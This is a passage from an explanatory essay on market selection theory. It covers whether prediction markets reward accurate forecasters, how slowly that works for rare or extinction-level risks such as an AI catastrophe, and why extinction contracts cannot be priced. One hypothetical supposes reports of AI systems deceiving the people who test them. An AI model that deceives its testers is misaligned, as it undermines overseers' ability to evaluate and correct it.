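The limits on total resources matter too. Suppose everybody is equally patient but the economy grows by 2% a round, Ann has a risk aversion of 4, and Bob has a risk aversion of 1. The adjusted index in Blume and Easley's 2008 survey implies that Bob takes over, even though Ann is right about the 30%. Higher risk aversion also makes people want to spend more now if they expect to be richer later, so Ann saves less. In a shrinking economy, her risk aversion would help her instead. Massari notes that accurate forecasters still win in a growing economy if everybody has the same constant risk aversion, but there's no obvious reason why people who disagree about whether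 AI will bring explosive growth or ruin would have the same risk aversion.

The third condition is complete markets. Blume and Easley show in their 2006 paper that selection can fail without them. Bad forecasters can then keep their money because nobody can bet against them.

One theorem in the 2006 paper, which compares traders two at a time, can also give wrong answers, a problem Massari says he first raised in his *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2013). His counterexample adds a copycat to a market of two equally wrong traders, like Bob with his 40% and Carol with her 60%. The copycat always adopts the belief of whichever trader has made more money so far. Because she switches only after the new leader has pulled ahead, with Bob and Carol's numbers she loses a third of her wealth relative to the new leader at each change. The lead changes infinitely often, so her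 share of the market's wealth shrinks toward zero. Pairwise comparison wrongly implied that she would take over the market.

Massari's test compares each trader with the whole market. If all traders are equally patient, a trader's share of wealth shrinks toward zero if and only if her forecasts are less accurate than those of a Bayesian observer who gives some weight to every trader's beliefs.

### Traders who learn

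Nearly all the traders so far have kept the same belief forever, but real traders learn. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) analyzes which ways of learning survive, using a measure from computer science called regret. A trader's regret is the natural logarithm of how many times as much money they would have had if they had used the best fixed strategy in hindsight. If the event happens in 31 of 100 rounds, that strategy is to put 31% on Yes every time. Ann, who put 30% on Yes, would have had 1.02 times as much money, so her regret is 0.02. Bob, who put 20% on Yes, would have had 29 times as much, so his regret is 3.4.

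The logarithm of two traders' wealth ratio equals the difference between their regrets plus a constant set by their starting wealth. Easley and colleagues use this to show that a trader survives if and only if her regret never exceeds any rival's by more than a fixed amount.

Computer scientists have designed "no-regret" methods, whose average regret per round shrinks to zero. These methods need no theory of what causes the event. A simple one is to bet (events so far + 1)/(rounds so far + 2) on Yes, which starts at 50% and then follows the record. When the true chance is 30%, somebody using this rule overtakes Bob after about 50 rounds on average, but she keeps falling behind Ann. After 156 rounds she typically has about a seventh of what Ann's strategy would have given her, and that fraction keeps shrinking, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. So somebody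 using a method that computer scientists consider successful still ends up with almost none of the wealth when competing with somebody who knows the true chance.

A Bayesian trader can do better if she starts with a short list of possible probabilities that includes the right one. Suppose she considers 20% and 30% equally likely and updates after each round. However long the market runs, she'll have at least half of what she would have had by betting 30% from the start, so she survives alongside Ann. Blume and Easley found that Bayesians who start with wide ranges of possibilities all learn the truth eventually, but those who have to estimate more quantities learn more slowly, and that's enough to drive them out of the market.

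The result reverses if the list leaves out the truth. A Bayesian who considers only 20% and 25% becomes certain of 25%, loses a little every round, and ends up with a vanishing share of the money against any no-regret learner. Easley and colleagues show that this happens however small the error is, although a small error can take a very long time to matter. An inaccurate Bayesian can expect to hold most of the money against an accurate one for a time at most roughly proportional to 1/(error²), so the limit is about a hundred times as long for an error of one percentage point as for an error of ten. They also show that a Bayesian whose list includes the truth never settles on it if she randomly overweights or underweights each new observation, even slightly and with no bias either way.

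For an unprecedented risk, nobody can be confident that their list of possibilities includes the right one. This favors the method that assumes less and needs only outcomes to learn from. But when a risk has never materialized, the only outcome observed is that it did not happen.

Learning from a long record can also make a forecaster slow to adjust when the world changes. Suppose a Bayesian thinks the chance of an event is either 20% or 30%, and the true chance is 20% for 500 rounds. She then gives odds of about 400,000 to 1 against 30%. If the true chance jumps to 30%, she needs about 460 more rounds on average before she thinks the two are equally likely. Easley and colleagues propose adding a tiny amount of weight to every possibility after each update, so that none is ruled out completely and she can adjust much faster.

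Market prices have the same problem, because wealth shares follow Bayes' rule. After those 500 quiet rounds, a trader who had always said 30% would have almost no money left, so her opinion would barely affect the price when she became right. New money could correct the price faster than her winnings would, but only if somebody with money recognized the change before the outcomes made it obvious.

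## How long does this take when the event is rare or has never happened?

Suppose Ann and Bob now trade a yearly contract on a disaster. Ann correctly thinks the disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, while Bob thinks the chance is 0.1%. To keep the arithmetic simple, both have logarithmic utility, and a disaster moves money between them without changing the total. Ann has a tenth of the money, so the contract costs 0.19 cents.

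As before, each outcome multiplies the ratio of Ann's wealth to Bob's by her probability for what happened divided by his. A quiet year multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or 0.991, so Ann falls about 0.9% behind. A disaster multiplies it by 0.01/0.001, or ten. Ann's average gain per year, in logarithms, is:

0.01 × log(10) + 0.99 × log(0.991) = 0.023 − 0.009 = 0.014

To go from a tenth of the money to nine-tenths, Ann needs a total gain of 4.39, which takes about 312 years at this rate.

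The transfer takes only 312 years because Bob's estimate is wrong by a factor of ten. In the example where the event had a 30% chance, he put it at 20%, or two-thirds of the true figure. If he made the same proportional mistake here and said 0.67%, the transfer would take about 6,000 years.

Settling the contract every day wouldn't speed this up. Each day's chance of a disaster is about one in 36,000, and Ann's average gain over a year is still 0.014, because daily contracts don't produce more disasters. The transfer would be faster if the disaster could strike in more places. If a hundred cities each had their own contract and their own independent 1% risk, it would take about three years. Failures of AI systems would be much less independent than that if most systems ran on the same few models.

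### Long losing streaks

Ann would lose about 0.8% of her money in nearly every year. There is an 82% chance that the event doesn't happen in the first 20 years, in which case Bob would have gained about 20% on her. There is a 67% chance that she never wins in a 40-year career. Anyone who ranked them by profit would conclude that Bob was the better forecaster.

A single disaster then makes up for 254 quiet years. After a century, Ann's position depends almost entirely on how many disasters there have been:

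| Disasters in 100 years | Chance | Ann's share of the money | Price of the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 4% | 0.14 cents |
| One | 37% | 31% | 0.38 cents |
| Two | 18% | 82% | 0.84 cents |
| Three or more | 8% | 98% or more | at least 0.98 cents |

There's a 74% chance that the price is still less than half the true risk after a hundred years of trading. Even after 312 years, there's an 18% chance that Ann has a smaller share than she started with.

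Traders who overestimate the risk lose money much faster than those who underestimate it, because they overpay for insurance every quiet year, while complacent traders lose only when the disaster happens. If Bob thought the chance was 10% instead of 0.1%, he would still be wrong by a factor of ten, but Ann's share of the money would grow from a tenth to nine-tenths in about 62 years. A long quiet period can therefore drive alarmists out of a market while complacent traders remain.

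### Cautious traders and impatient ones

These figures assume bets so large that a disaster in the first year would cost Bob 47% of his wealth. More cautious traders bet less, so each outcome moves less money and the process takes longer, though caution may not change who wins in the end. In Chen and colleagues' model of rare disasters, when a disaster happens, the relative consumption of two traders with risk aversion of 4 changes only by the fourth root of the ratio between the probabilities they gave it. A disaster would then multiply Ann's consumption relative to Bob's by 1.8 instead of ten, and the 312 years would become about 1,250.

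Chen and colleagues also calculate how wealth shifts over 50 years between optimists, who put the chance of a disaster at 0.1% a year, and pessimists, who put it at 1.7%. Optimists who start with 10% of the wealth end up with 12.2% if there are no disasters, 6.0% if there is one and 2.9% if there are two. If the pessimists are right, there is a 43% chance of no disaster in that time and a 36% chance of exactly one. The optimists would then be badly wrong, but they would most likely still have at least 6% of the wealth, enough to keep making insurance cheaper. When a disaster does happen, the optimists can no longer afford to sell as much insurance, so its price jumps even though the risk hasn't changed.

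Investors who are wrong about ordinary economic growth should lose their wealth much faster than those who are wrong about rare events, because every year's growth figure is evidence. In an example from Chen and colleagues, growth averages 2.5% a year and varies by about two points around that. Investors who expect 0% start with 99% of the wealth, and there's a 92% chance that they have less than 1% of it after 50 years.

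But that is a very large mistake. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) also studies investors who are wrong about average growth, and finds that selection is "excessively slow" with realistic numbers. The size of the mistake probably explains most of the difference between the two results. If the investors in Chen and colleagues' example expected 2% growth instead of 0%, their mistake would be a fifth as large, and they would take 25 times as long to lose the same wealth. An accurate rival would need about 560 years to go from a tenth of consumption to nine-tenths.

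Yan also finds that if investors' preferences differ even slightly, an investor whose beliefs stay far from the truth can come to dominate the market. This is a serious problem for rare events because the reward for accuracy is so small. Ann's advantage over Bob is now only about 1.4% a year, so Bob would still end up with nearly all the wealth if he saved 98% of his each year and she saved 96.5% of hers.

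### When nobody survives the disaster

Now suppose the disaster is human extinction, and Ann and Bob keep betting even though sensible traders might never buy a contract they couldn't collect on.

Anyone still around to look back sees only quiet years. Ann falls 0.9% further behind Bob in each of them, so after a century her share of the money has gone from 10% to about 4%, whether the true risk is 0.1%, 1% or 10% a year. The true risk affects only the chance that anyone is still around after a century, which is 90%, 37% or 0.003%, respectively.

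The same drift would occur even if nobody bet on extinction. Ann, a logarithmic trader who thinks the world has a 1% chance of ending within a year, saves 1% less than she otherwise would, while Bob saves only 0.1% less. Ann's wealth therefore falls relative to Bob's by the same 0.9% a year.

Surviving a year is evidence that the risk is low, so none of this is an error in the market's arithmetic. Suppose there are a thousand planets, half with a yearly extinction risk of 1% and half with a risk of 0.1%. After a century, about 183 of the riskier planets and 452 of the safer ones would still have people. Someone living on one of them who didn't know which kind it was should think there's a 71% chance that it's a safer one, and would be right to lean toward Bob's view.

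The market goes wrong because no one in it can ever see evidence that favors Ann's forecast. If the disaster were survivable, she would lose a little in most years but occasionally make a tenfold gain, which would more than cover her losses on average. When the disaster is extinction, she still has the yearly losses but can never collect the gain. Bob's forecast did badly on the 317 riskier planets that died out, but no one survived there to collect from him.

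A trader who thinks extinction is impossible keeps gaining on everybody else, whereas the first survivable disaster would bankrupt a trader who had thought it impossible. The price of a bet on extinction therefore drifts toward the lowest probability that any trader believes, even if that is zero. A study of which traders had made money could never find that the pessimists had done better. Smaller accidents or new research might still make people more worried, but a settled bet on extinction never could.

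### A risk that keeps changing

All these calculations assume that the risk stays the same for centuries. That assumption is implausible for AI, because the systems and their uses change every few months.

Suppose another trader, Dora, thinks the chance of an AI disaster is 0.1% this year and will double every year, while Bob still thinks it will stay at 0.1% forever. After five quiet years, Dora has lost only 2.6% relative to Bob, because they mostly agreed about those years. In the sixth year, she thinks the chance is 3.2%, and he thinks it's 0.1%. Trading has barely changed their relative wealth, so the price that year depends almost entirely on how much money each of them started with.

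If Dora is right, there's a 72% chance that the disaster happens within ten years, so a mechanism that takes centuries to reward her is no help. A longer record from before the risk started rising couldn't settle the disagreement either, because she and Bob disagree about what comes next, and both would expect quiet years while systems are weak.

### Learning from the same evidence

If Ann and Bob changed their minds as evidence came in, the price could become accurate without much money changing hands. In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two people who see the same events and update by Bayes' rule will eventually make nearly the same predictions, as long as neither rules out something that the other considers possible. That condition fails if Ann and Bob are each certain of a different long-run rate. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* shows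 that their predictions would then never get any closer.

People who are less certain do converge, but this can be slow even with plentiful data. In QuantEcon's example, two people start out expecting a coin to land heads 11% and 89% of the time, and the true figure is 65%. After 600 flips, they differ by about one percentage point on the chance that the next flip is heads. But they can still differ by 23 points on some questions about the whole future, such as whether the long-run share of heads will be above a particular number.

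With rare events, even the forecasts for next year take a very long time to converge. Suppose Ann starts out as if she had seen one disaster in 100 years, and Bob as if he had seen one in 1,000. After a century with no disasters, Ann thinks the yearly risk is 0.5%, and Bob thinks it's 0.09%. After a thousand years without one, their estimates are 0.09% and 0.05%, so they still disagree by nearly a factor of two.

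Nobody could learn much faster from this record, because it contains so little information. Chen and colleagues point out that a century without a disaster can't rule out a yearly risk of 3% by the usual statistical standard, since at that risk about 5% of centuries would still pass without one. But a century of growth figures is enough to estimate average growth to within about half a percentage point. Chen and colleagues expect people who disagree about disaster risk at the start to keep disagreeing for a long time.

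Learning can be just as slow for people who start out too worried. In *Diverse Beliefs, Survival and the Market Price of Risk*, Cogley and Sargent (2009) model a market where some people know the odds of moving between good and bad times and others have to learn them. They ask how quickly prices approach the level they'd have if everybody knew the odds. A follow-up, Cogley, Sargent and Tsyrennikov's *Market Prices of Risk with Diverse Beliefs, Learning, and Catastrophes*, adds a rare deep contraction in which the economy shrinks by 10%. In the model, one recession year in ten is a deep contraction, but the less informed people start out believing that half of them are. They therefore put the long-run chance of a deep contraction at 7.1% a year, when the true chance is 1.4%.

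The less-informed group uses Bayes' rule and never misreads the evidence, but it learns about deep contractions only in recessions, which occur about one year in seven. After a century, it will have seen around 14 recession years, one or two of them deep. It would then still think that about 27% of recessions are deep and that the yearly risk of a deep contraction is 3.8%. If people can bet on every outcome, the better-informed group gets richer on average by selling the other group overpriced insurance, though it loses heavily whenever a deep contraction happens.

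### When more evidence doesn't produce agreement

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem concerns predictions of what people will observe, such as coin flips or recessions. But people often watch one thing to learn about another, such as whether AI systems are controllable. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that two people can then disagree forever, even if they see the same evidence and have only tiny doubts about what it means.

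Suppose two people want to know whether a claim is true, and they see an endless series of reports for and against it. The first person is almost sure that if the claim is true, 70% of the reports will support it. The second is almost sure that 71% will. Each also thinks there's a tiny chance that the reports are worthless and any percentage could come up. In the long run, 70% of the reports support the claim.

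The first person concludes that the claim is true. The second has seen so many reports that 70% can't be a chance deviation from 71%, so she decides the reports are worthless and returns to her initial belief. If one of them initially gave the claim a one-third chance of being true and the other gave it two-thirds, their beliefs end up at least a third apart. Before seeing any reports, each is almost certain that they will learn the truth and the other won't.

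Acemoglu and colleagues describe inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons program. Finding radioactive residue at three sites would be close to proof, but if the inspectors find it everywhere in the country, they should suspect their instruments. People do discount evidence that doesn't fit what they expected, even if this example seems contrived.

In this theory, the size of the disagreement depends on how much probability people give to percentages far from the one they expect. If that probability falls off quickly, as in a bell curve, small doubts cause only small disagreements, but if it falls off slowly, the disagreement can stay large however small the doubts were. In the second case, the two people's beliefs can still be very close for a long time before they separate again, so a period of agreement doesn't prove that they have settled the question.

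An unprecedented risk seems especially likely to leave people with doubts of the second kind, because nobody has seen which warning signs come before it. Suppose Ann and Bob both expect about 40 reports next year of AI systems deceiving the people who test them. Ann thinks many reports would mean the systems are hard to control. Bob thinks they would mean testers are good at catching problems early. A contract on the number of reports would settle every year, but it would never move money between them, because they agree about the number. The price of a contract on an AI catastrophe would still depend on how much money each of them has.

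## When do poor forecasters keep their money or go on moving prices?

In the calculations so far, the better forecaster slowly gets the money if bets keep settling and traders are equally patient. Around 1990, four economists argued that this doesn't always happen, even in an ordinary stock market, because poor forecasters create a risk that good forecasters don't want to take.

*Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) models a market with noise traders, who act on mistaken beliefs as if they were information. The market has two assets that pay the same fixed dividend forever. Anyone can exchange the first for $100 at any time, so its price never changes. The second ought to be worth $100 too, but its supply is fixed and it sells for whatever people will pay. People buy when they are young and sell to the next generation when they are old. In each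 generation, the noise traders share a mood that makes them misjudge the second asset's future price by a random amount, while the other investors judge it correctly.

An informed investor may think the second asset is underpriced at $60, but she buys less of it than she otherwise would because she will have to sell it to the next generation, whose noise traders could be even more pessimistic. The dividend is certain, and the only risk in holding the asset comes from changes in other traders' opinions. That risk lowers the price, which raises the return for anyone willing to hold the asset.

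Noise traders who are optimistic on average hold more of the risky asset than informed investors do, so they can earn more. Suppose half of all investors are noise traders, who overestimate the next price by $50 on average, with a standard deviation of $50. Suppose also that a safe investment doubles over a generation and that everybody strongly dislikes risk. In the model, the asset would sell for $100 without noise traders. Their optimism adds $25 to the average price, and investors' fear of swings in that optimism subtracts $62.50, so the asset sells for $62.50 on average. Each unit then earns $37.50 more per generation than the same money invested safely. The average noise trader holds 1.4 units and the average informed investor 0.6, and the extra 0.8 units earn the noise trader $30. He loses $20 of that by buying most when the price is high, which leaves him $10 ahead of the informed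 investor.

The result depends on noise traders being moderately optimistic. With these numbers, they earn less than informed investors if their average error is below $25 or above $100.

De Long and colleagues did not claim that noise traders' higher average returns prove they survive. Those returns also swing more, and a few people getting very rich can raise the average while nearly everyone else gets poor. They asked what would happen if a few newcomers in each generation copied whichever group had recently earned more. With the numbers above, noise traders multiply if they start with more than 40% of the population and die out if they start with less. If newcomers consider risk as well as return, noise traders dwindle.

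The model also depends on informed investors having short horizons. If they could wait for the noise traders' mood to recover, they would buy more and push the price closer to $100. Settlement dates therefore matter for event contracts. Moods can't change what a contract pays when it settles next month, but someone who buys a contract that settles in 2050 may have to sell it in 2030, at a price that depends on how people feel about AI that year.

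### Getting rich by underestimating risk

*The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) presents a second model, in which noise traders misjudge how much returns vary and have no effect on prices. The probability that they come to hold a large share of total wealth can be close to one, even though they take excessive risks and spend more.

Some simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose shares return six percentage points a year more than cash, with a standard deviation of 20 points. An investor with a risk aversion of 3 who knows this should put half her money in shares. Somebody equally cautious who thinks the variance is half its true size will put in everything. If x is the fraction of wealth in shares, the long-run growth rate above cash is roughly:

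growth = 6% × x − ½ × 4% × x²

The accurate investor's wealth grows 2.5% a year faster than cash, and the mistaken investor's grows 4% faster. The accurate investor hasn't made an error, because she prefers steadier returns to faster growth. But people whose wealth grows faster gain more influence on prices, whatever their reasons. Underestimating the variance too much removes this advantage. Somebody who thinks it is a sixth of its true size would borrow to invest three times her wealth, and her wealth would grow only as fast as cash.

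*Wealth Evolution and Distorted Financial Forecasts* (LeBaron, 2007) found a similar pattern in simulated markets where traders forecast weekly returns. Wealth flowed to the best forecasting rules if everyone had logarithmic utility, but to rules that were far from the best under other attitudes to risk. Wealth also moved slowly. Even in a simpler version without forecasting, the winning strategy took 30 to 40 years to pull clearly ahead, and results still varied widely between runs after 500 years.

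Both models take prices as given, and Blume and Easley object that this leaves nobody on the other side of the noise traders' bets. If noise traders became rich, prices would reflect their mistakes, and informed traders might be able to profit from those mistakes.

They also object to the argument that noise traders can thrive as a group while each of them almost certainly fails. In their example, each trader bets on a separate coin, and every dollar bet on the correct side returns two dollars. If every coin lands heads 60% of the time, a logarithmic trader who knows this puts 60% of her money on heads and 40% on tails, while one who believes in 90% heads puts 90% on heads. The overconfident trader's wealth grows by 16% a round on average, against 4% for the accurate one. But the 16% average comes almost entirely from people who win about 93% of their flips. In the long run, nearly every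 overconfident trader loses about 25% a round, and nearly every accurate one gains 2%.

An infinite crowd always contains some people that lucky, so the overconfident group would keep growing faster forever. In a crowd of a million, probably nobody would have such a record after 50 rounds. Blume and Easley conclude that the infinite crowd is a mathematical artifact, since real economies have finitely many people. They are right about the long run, but 50 rounds of a yearly contract take 50 years, and until then a few lucky people can keep a badly informed group rich.

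### Moving prices with almost no money

Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2003), in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, showed that whether traders keep their wealth and whether they influence prices are separate questions. Economists had mostly assumed that traders who lose their wealth also lose their influence. In the paper's model, a company pays one dividend at a distant date, and people consume nothing until then. Two traders start with equal wealth. One knows the dividend's average growth rate, and the other is wrong about it.

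In one example, two traders have logarithmic utility and a horizon of 400 years. The dividend grows by 12% a year with a volatility of 18%, but one trader wrongly thinks it shrinks by about 1% a year. After a century in which good and bad luck balance out, he owns less than a hundred-billionth of the wealth. The share price is still about five times as volatile as it would be without him, and his influence lasts for about the first third of the 400 years.

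The pessimist can still move the share price because he puts what remains of his money into claims that pay only if the economy collapses. Those claims are cheap, and a dollar spent on one moves its price more if there would be less to consume in that outcome. The share price depends heavily on the same outcomes because a dollar would be worth much more in them. The example shows that such influence is possible, but not that it is common, because the pessimist's error is enormous.

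Traders with little money can move the price of an event contract on a rare disaster without such an extreme error. Suppose people with 99.9% of the money put the chance of a disaster at 0.1%, and people with the other 0.1% put it at 50%. The wealth-weighted average belief is 0.15%, so the smaller group has raised the price by half. If the disaster happened, that group's share of the money would jump to a third. *Market Selection*, a later paper by Kogan, Ross and colleagues, shows more generally that a trader's influence on prices depends on how much their share of consumption would change, not on how large it is.

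The 2003 model also partly supports the idea that optimists prosper. If both traders have a risk aversion of 2 and volatility is 18%, a trader who overestimates growth by up to about 6.5 percentage points a year eventually takes nearly everything from the accurate one. Pessimists always lose out. The accurate trader gives up money in ordinary times to have more in bad times, which she prefers even though her wealth grows more slowly.

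*Market Selection* shows that accurate forecasters win if total resources stay within fixed bounds, as Blume and Easley assumed, or if people's relative risk aversion does. Otherwise, the outcome depends on how large people's forecasting errors are compared with their risk aversion. If people became more and more cautious as they got richer, they would bet less and less, and money could stop changing hands before the poor forecasters had lost theirs.

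### A patient doubter

The selection theorem also assumes that traders are equally patient. Suppose Ann and Bob again bet on a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening each year, which Bob puts at 0.1%, but Ann's discount factor is 0.960 and Bob's is 0.975. With logarithmic utility, she spends 4% of her wealth each year and he spends 2.5%. A university endowment and a retired couple living off their savings could easily differ by that much.

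When Ann and Bob were equally patient, one disaster made up for Ann's losses over 254 quiet years. Now that Bob saves more, she loses more in each quiet year, so a disaster makes up for only 93 of them. There are 99 quiet years for every disaster on average, so Bob comes out slightly ahead.

His survival index is −0.0394 and hers is −0.0408, so in the long run he owns nearly everything, and the contract trades at 0.1 cents when it should trade at 1 cent. His advantage is so small that he would need about 3,000 years to go from a tenth of the money to nine-tenths, and for most of that time luck would matter more than patience or accuracy.

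### When nobody can take the other side

Poor forecasters lose money when somebody can bet against them, but in an incomplete market some of those bets don't exist. Blume and Easley give a simple example with one asset, which always doubles a buyer's money. One buyer knows this, and the other always expects the asset to triple her money. Both have a risk aversion of one-half, which makes people save more when they expect higher returns. The accurate buyer saves a quarter of her wealth each period, and the optimist saves three-eighths.

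Both earn the same return, so the optimist's wealth relative to the accurate buyer's grows by half every period. If they start with equal wealth, the accurate buyer has less than 2% of their combined wealth after ten periods. She knows that the optimist is wrong but cannot profit from his error. If she could sell him a contract that pays only when the asset triples in value, he would lose his money to her.

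A lack of insurance can protect pessimists in the same way. Suppose two people each earn $100 this year and expect $100 next year, unless a disaster cuts it to $60. The true chance of the disaster is 1%. They have logarithmic utility, value both years equally and earn no interest, and nobody sells disaster insurance. The person who knows the odds saves 33 cents. The person who thinks the chance is 10% saves about $3. She enjoys this year a little less because of her mistake, but next year she is richer than the accurate person whether or not the disaster happens. If she could buy insurance, she would overpay for it and lose money in every year without a disaster, as alarmists did in the earlier examples.

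A more realistic model needs borrowing limits, because people can't promise money they may not have. Traders with mistaken beliefs survive in simulations where lenders require collateral (Rieger, 2018, *Wealth Dynamics and Asset Prices with Recursive Preferences and Heterogeneous Beliefs*). Cogley, Sargent and Tsyrennikov have also studied economies with incomplete markets where traders with different beliefs survive together.

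Some economists think it can be good for poor forecasters to keep their money. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) compares economies with and without restrictions such as borrowing limits and transaction costs, and describes circumstances in which the restrictions are desirable. A limit on betting stops people from ruining themselves over a disagreement, but it also stops prices from coming to reflect the views of whoever was right.

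### Optimists who save more

Even complete markets can fail to select accurate forecasters if people have "recursive" preferences, which economists often use in place of the standard ones. The standard model uses one number to describe both how much people dislike risk and how willing they are to put off consumption, so somebody with a risk aversion of 4 must also be very reluctant to save more when returns rise. Recursive preferences set the two attitudes separately.

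Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, shows that when traders have recursive preferences, less accurate traders can coexist with more accurate ones or even come to dominate the market. This happens for a broad range of plausible parameter values when people dislike risk more than the standard model would imply from their saving behavior.

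The selection theorem fails because the effect of beliefs on saving no longer cancels out. A trader with a small share of the wealth faces prices that reflect other people's beliefs. Those prices look like bargains to her, so she expects high returns. If high expected returns make her save more, her wealth can recover even if she is mistaken. Suppose she expects 10% a year where other people expect 5%, and her elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures her willingness to shift consumption over time, is 1.5. By the standard formula for saving at a known return, she saves about 2.4% more a year than they do, which exceeds the 1.4% a year that accuracy was worth in the example of the 1% disaster.

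In *Survival in speculative markets* (Dindo, 2019), a trader's survival depends on both her "effective" discount factor, which describes how she spreads consumption over time, and her "effective" beliefs, which describe how she spreads it across outcomes. A poor forecaster can therefore make up for a disadvantage in one with an advantage in the other.

### Lucky winners and accurate prices

A market's price can still become accurate when the skilled forecasters lose. Massari (2014), in *Market Selection in Large Economies... Its just a matter of Luck!*, assumes infinitely many traders, an assumption Blume and Easley rejected. He argues that this is a good approximation when too few bets have settled to tell similar strategies apart, as is usual for rare risks.

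In his model, members of a skilled group start with no opinion about the chance of an event and learn from outcomes by Bayes' rule. Members of an unskilled group never learn. Each has a different fixed belief, and together they cover every possible probability. If everybody's risk aversion is above 1, the skilled group ends up with the money. If it is exactly 1, both groups survive. If it is below 1, the unskilled group takes over, because nearly all its members think prices are wrong and save more to exploit them. Within that group, the money goes to the people whose fixed belief was close to the observed frequency. The price therefore ends up accurate, although nobody could have predicted whose beliefs would set it.

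Trading moves money to better forecasters only if the record of past outcomes is informative. If a disaster has never happened, a probability of zero fits that record best, so the trader who thought it was impossible has, by luck, gained the most.

Prices can also become more accurate than any trader if traders take them into account. In *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*, Pietro Dindo and Massari assume that each trader's forecast blends a fixed opinion with the market's own forecast. In their example, an event has a 50% chance of happening, one trader's opinion is 40%, and another's is 70%. If neither takes the price into account, the first trader eventually owns everything and the price settles at 40 cents.

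Now suppose each gives the market price 80% of the weight. When the first trader has nearly all the money, the price is about 40 cents. The second trader's blended forecast is then 46%, which is closer to the truth, so he starts winning. When he has nearly all the money, the price is about 70 cents and the first trader's blend is 64%, so she starts winning. Neither can win all the money, and the price stays near 50 cents. The more weight people give to the market, the closer the long-run price gets to the truth, as long as their opinions lie on both sides of it.

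Each trader has to give the market price enough weight. If the second trader gave it only 10%, his blended forecast would be 67% when the price was 40 cents, and he would lose everything. If the first trader ignored the price while the second followed it, both would survive, but the price would be no more accurate in the long run than the first trader's opinion.

With a rare disaster, the rebalancing would again take centuries. Suppose the true risk is 1% a year, Bob's opinion is 0.1%, another trader's is 3%, and both give the market 80% of the weight. When Bob has nearly all the money, the other trader's blend is 0.68%, much closer to the true risk than Bob's forecast. But it earns him only about 1.3% a year on average, and those gains come in the rare years when the disaster happens. If the other trader's opinion were 0.3%, both opinions would be too low, so no blend of them could raise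 the price above 0.3 cents.

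## Can a bet on an AI catastrophe pay off?

A trader who is certain that AI will kill everyone would pay no more for a contract on extinction than someone who finds the idea absurd, because nobody would be left to collect. The contract's price therefore doesn't reflect what either of them believes. In *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argued that market prices in general leave out extinction because it destroys investors along with their assets.

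Hanson thought prices might still provide indirect evidence about extinction, through what they imply about disasters that people would survive. The economists Pindyck and Wang used American data from 1947 to 2008, including the swings in share returns, to estimate how often sudden shocks destroy part of the country's capital. Hanson extended their formula to two centuries and got a chance of 1.6 in 100,000 for a shock that destroys more than half of it. He took this as a reason to doubt that extinction was likely, since even much smaller disasters seemed almost impossible. But when he replaced one number in the formula with an estimate from economic contractions, the chance of losing half the capital rose to 85%. Estimates that differ by a factor of 50,000 are little help in judging the chance of extinction. Hanson also acknowledged that the method would miss very large disasters that follow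 a different pattern from small ones, and an AI takeover need not follow the pattern of recessions.

### A price ratio that extinction can't change

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) restates Hanson's point in financial terms. A payment's price depends on the weight investors put today on a dollar received in each possible future, which economists call the stochastic discount factor. This weight is zero after extinction, and also in a future so abundant that nobody wants another dollar.

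If p is the chance that humanity goes extinct before a payment is due, then:

price = (1 − p) × average of (weight × payment) over the futures with survivors

Two payments due on the same date share the same (1 − p), which cancels when we divide one price by the other.

Suppose one contract pays a guaranteed $1 in ten years, and another pays $1 in ten years if AI has caused a major blackout by then. With no risk of human extinction, the guaranteed dollar costs 80 cents and the blackout contract costs 4 cents. If investors come to believe there's a 10% chance of extinction within the decade, and nothing else changes, the prices fall to 72 cents and 3.6 cents. The blackout contract still costs 5% as much as the guaranteed dollar.

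Andrews and Farboodi use this as a diagnostic for bond prices. If the ratio between two prices moves after some news about AI, a change in the chance of extinction can't have caused it. But an unchanged ratio doesn't show that the chance of extinction changed, because a change in investors' patience would also leave the ratio the same.

Prediction markets quote the price of Yes as a share of a guaranteed dollar on the settlement date. For a contract on extinction, Yes should cost nothing and No should cost as much as the guaranteed dollar, whether traders put the risk at zero or at 90%.

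The risk of extinction also lowers the prices of contracts on lesser disasters. Suppose there's a 4% chance that AI kills at least a million people this decade, and in half of those cases it kills everyone before the contract settles. A $1 contract on the event then pays in 2% of futures, and people survive in 98%. If we ignore the extra value of a dollar in bad times, the contract should trade at about 2 cents, which implies half the true probability. The price understates the probability by a larger fraction for worse disasters, because they are more likely to end in extinction.

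### Borrowing against the end of the world

Somebody who expects extinction can still profit by borrowing money now and spending it. Chow and colleagues give the example of a person who thinks there's a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and that her income will otherwise stay the same. If she borrows $10 at a real interest rate of zero, she expects to repay $5 on average. She wants to borrow until the rate reaches 100%, when she would have a 50% chance of repaying $20, or $10 on average.

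In general, the break-even rate is p/(1 − p). The table shows this rate for three levels of risk, and how much someone with logarithmic utility and an income of $50,000 would borrow for a year if the loan were interest-free.

| Chance of extinction within a year | Break-even real interest rate | Amount she borrows at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | $500 |
| 10% | 11% | $2,600 |
| 50% | 100% | $16,700 |

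She borrows so little, even at 50%, because each extra dollar of spending this year is worth less to her than the one before, and she has a good chance of being alive and poor next year.

The economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks fears of extinction from AI are fanciful, remarks in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026) that he has never met an AI "doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively. That is a reasonable challenge to people who expect to die within a few years, but not to somebody who puts the risk at 2% a year. The real interest rate on 30-year US government debt was 2.75% in March 2026, according to the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Even if she could borrow at that rate, she would do better to save, because the rate is higher than the risk.

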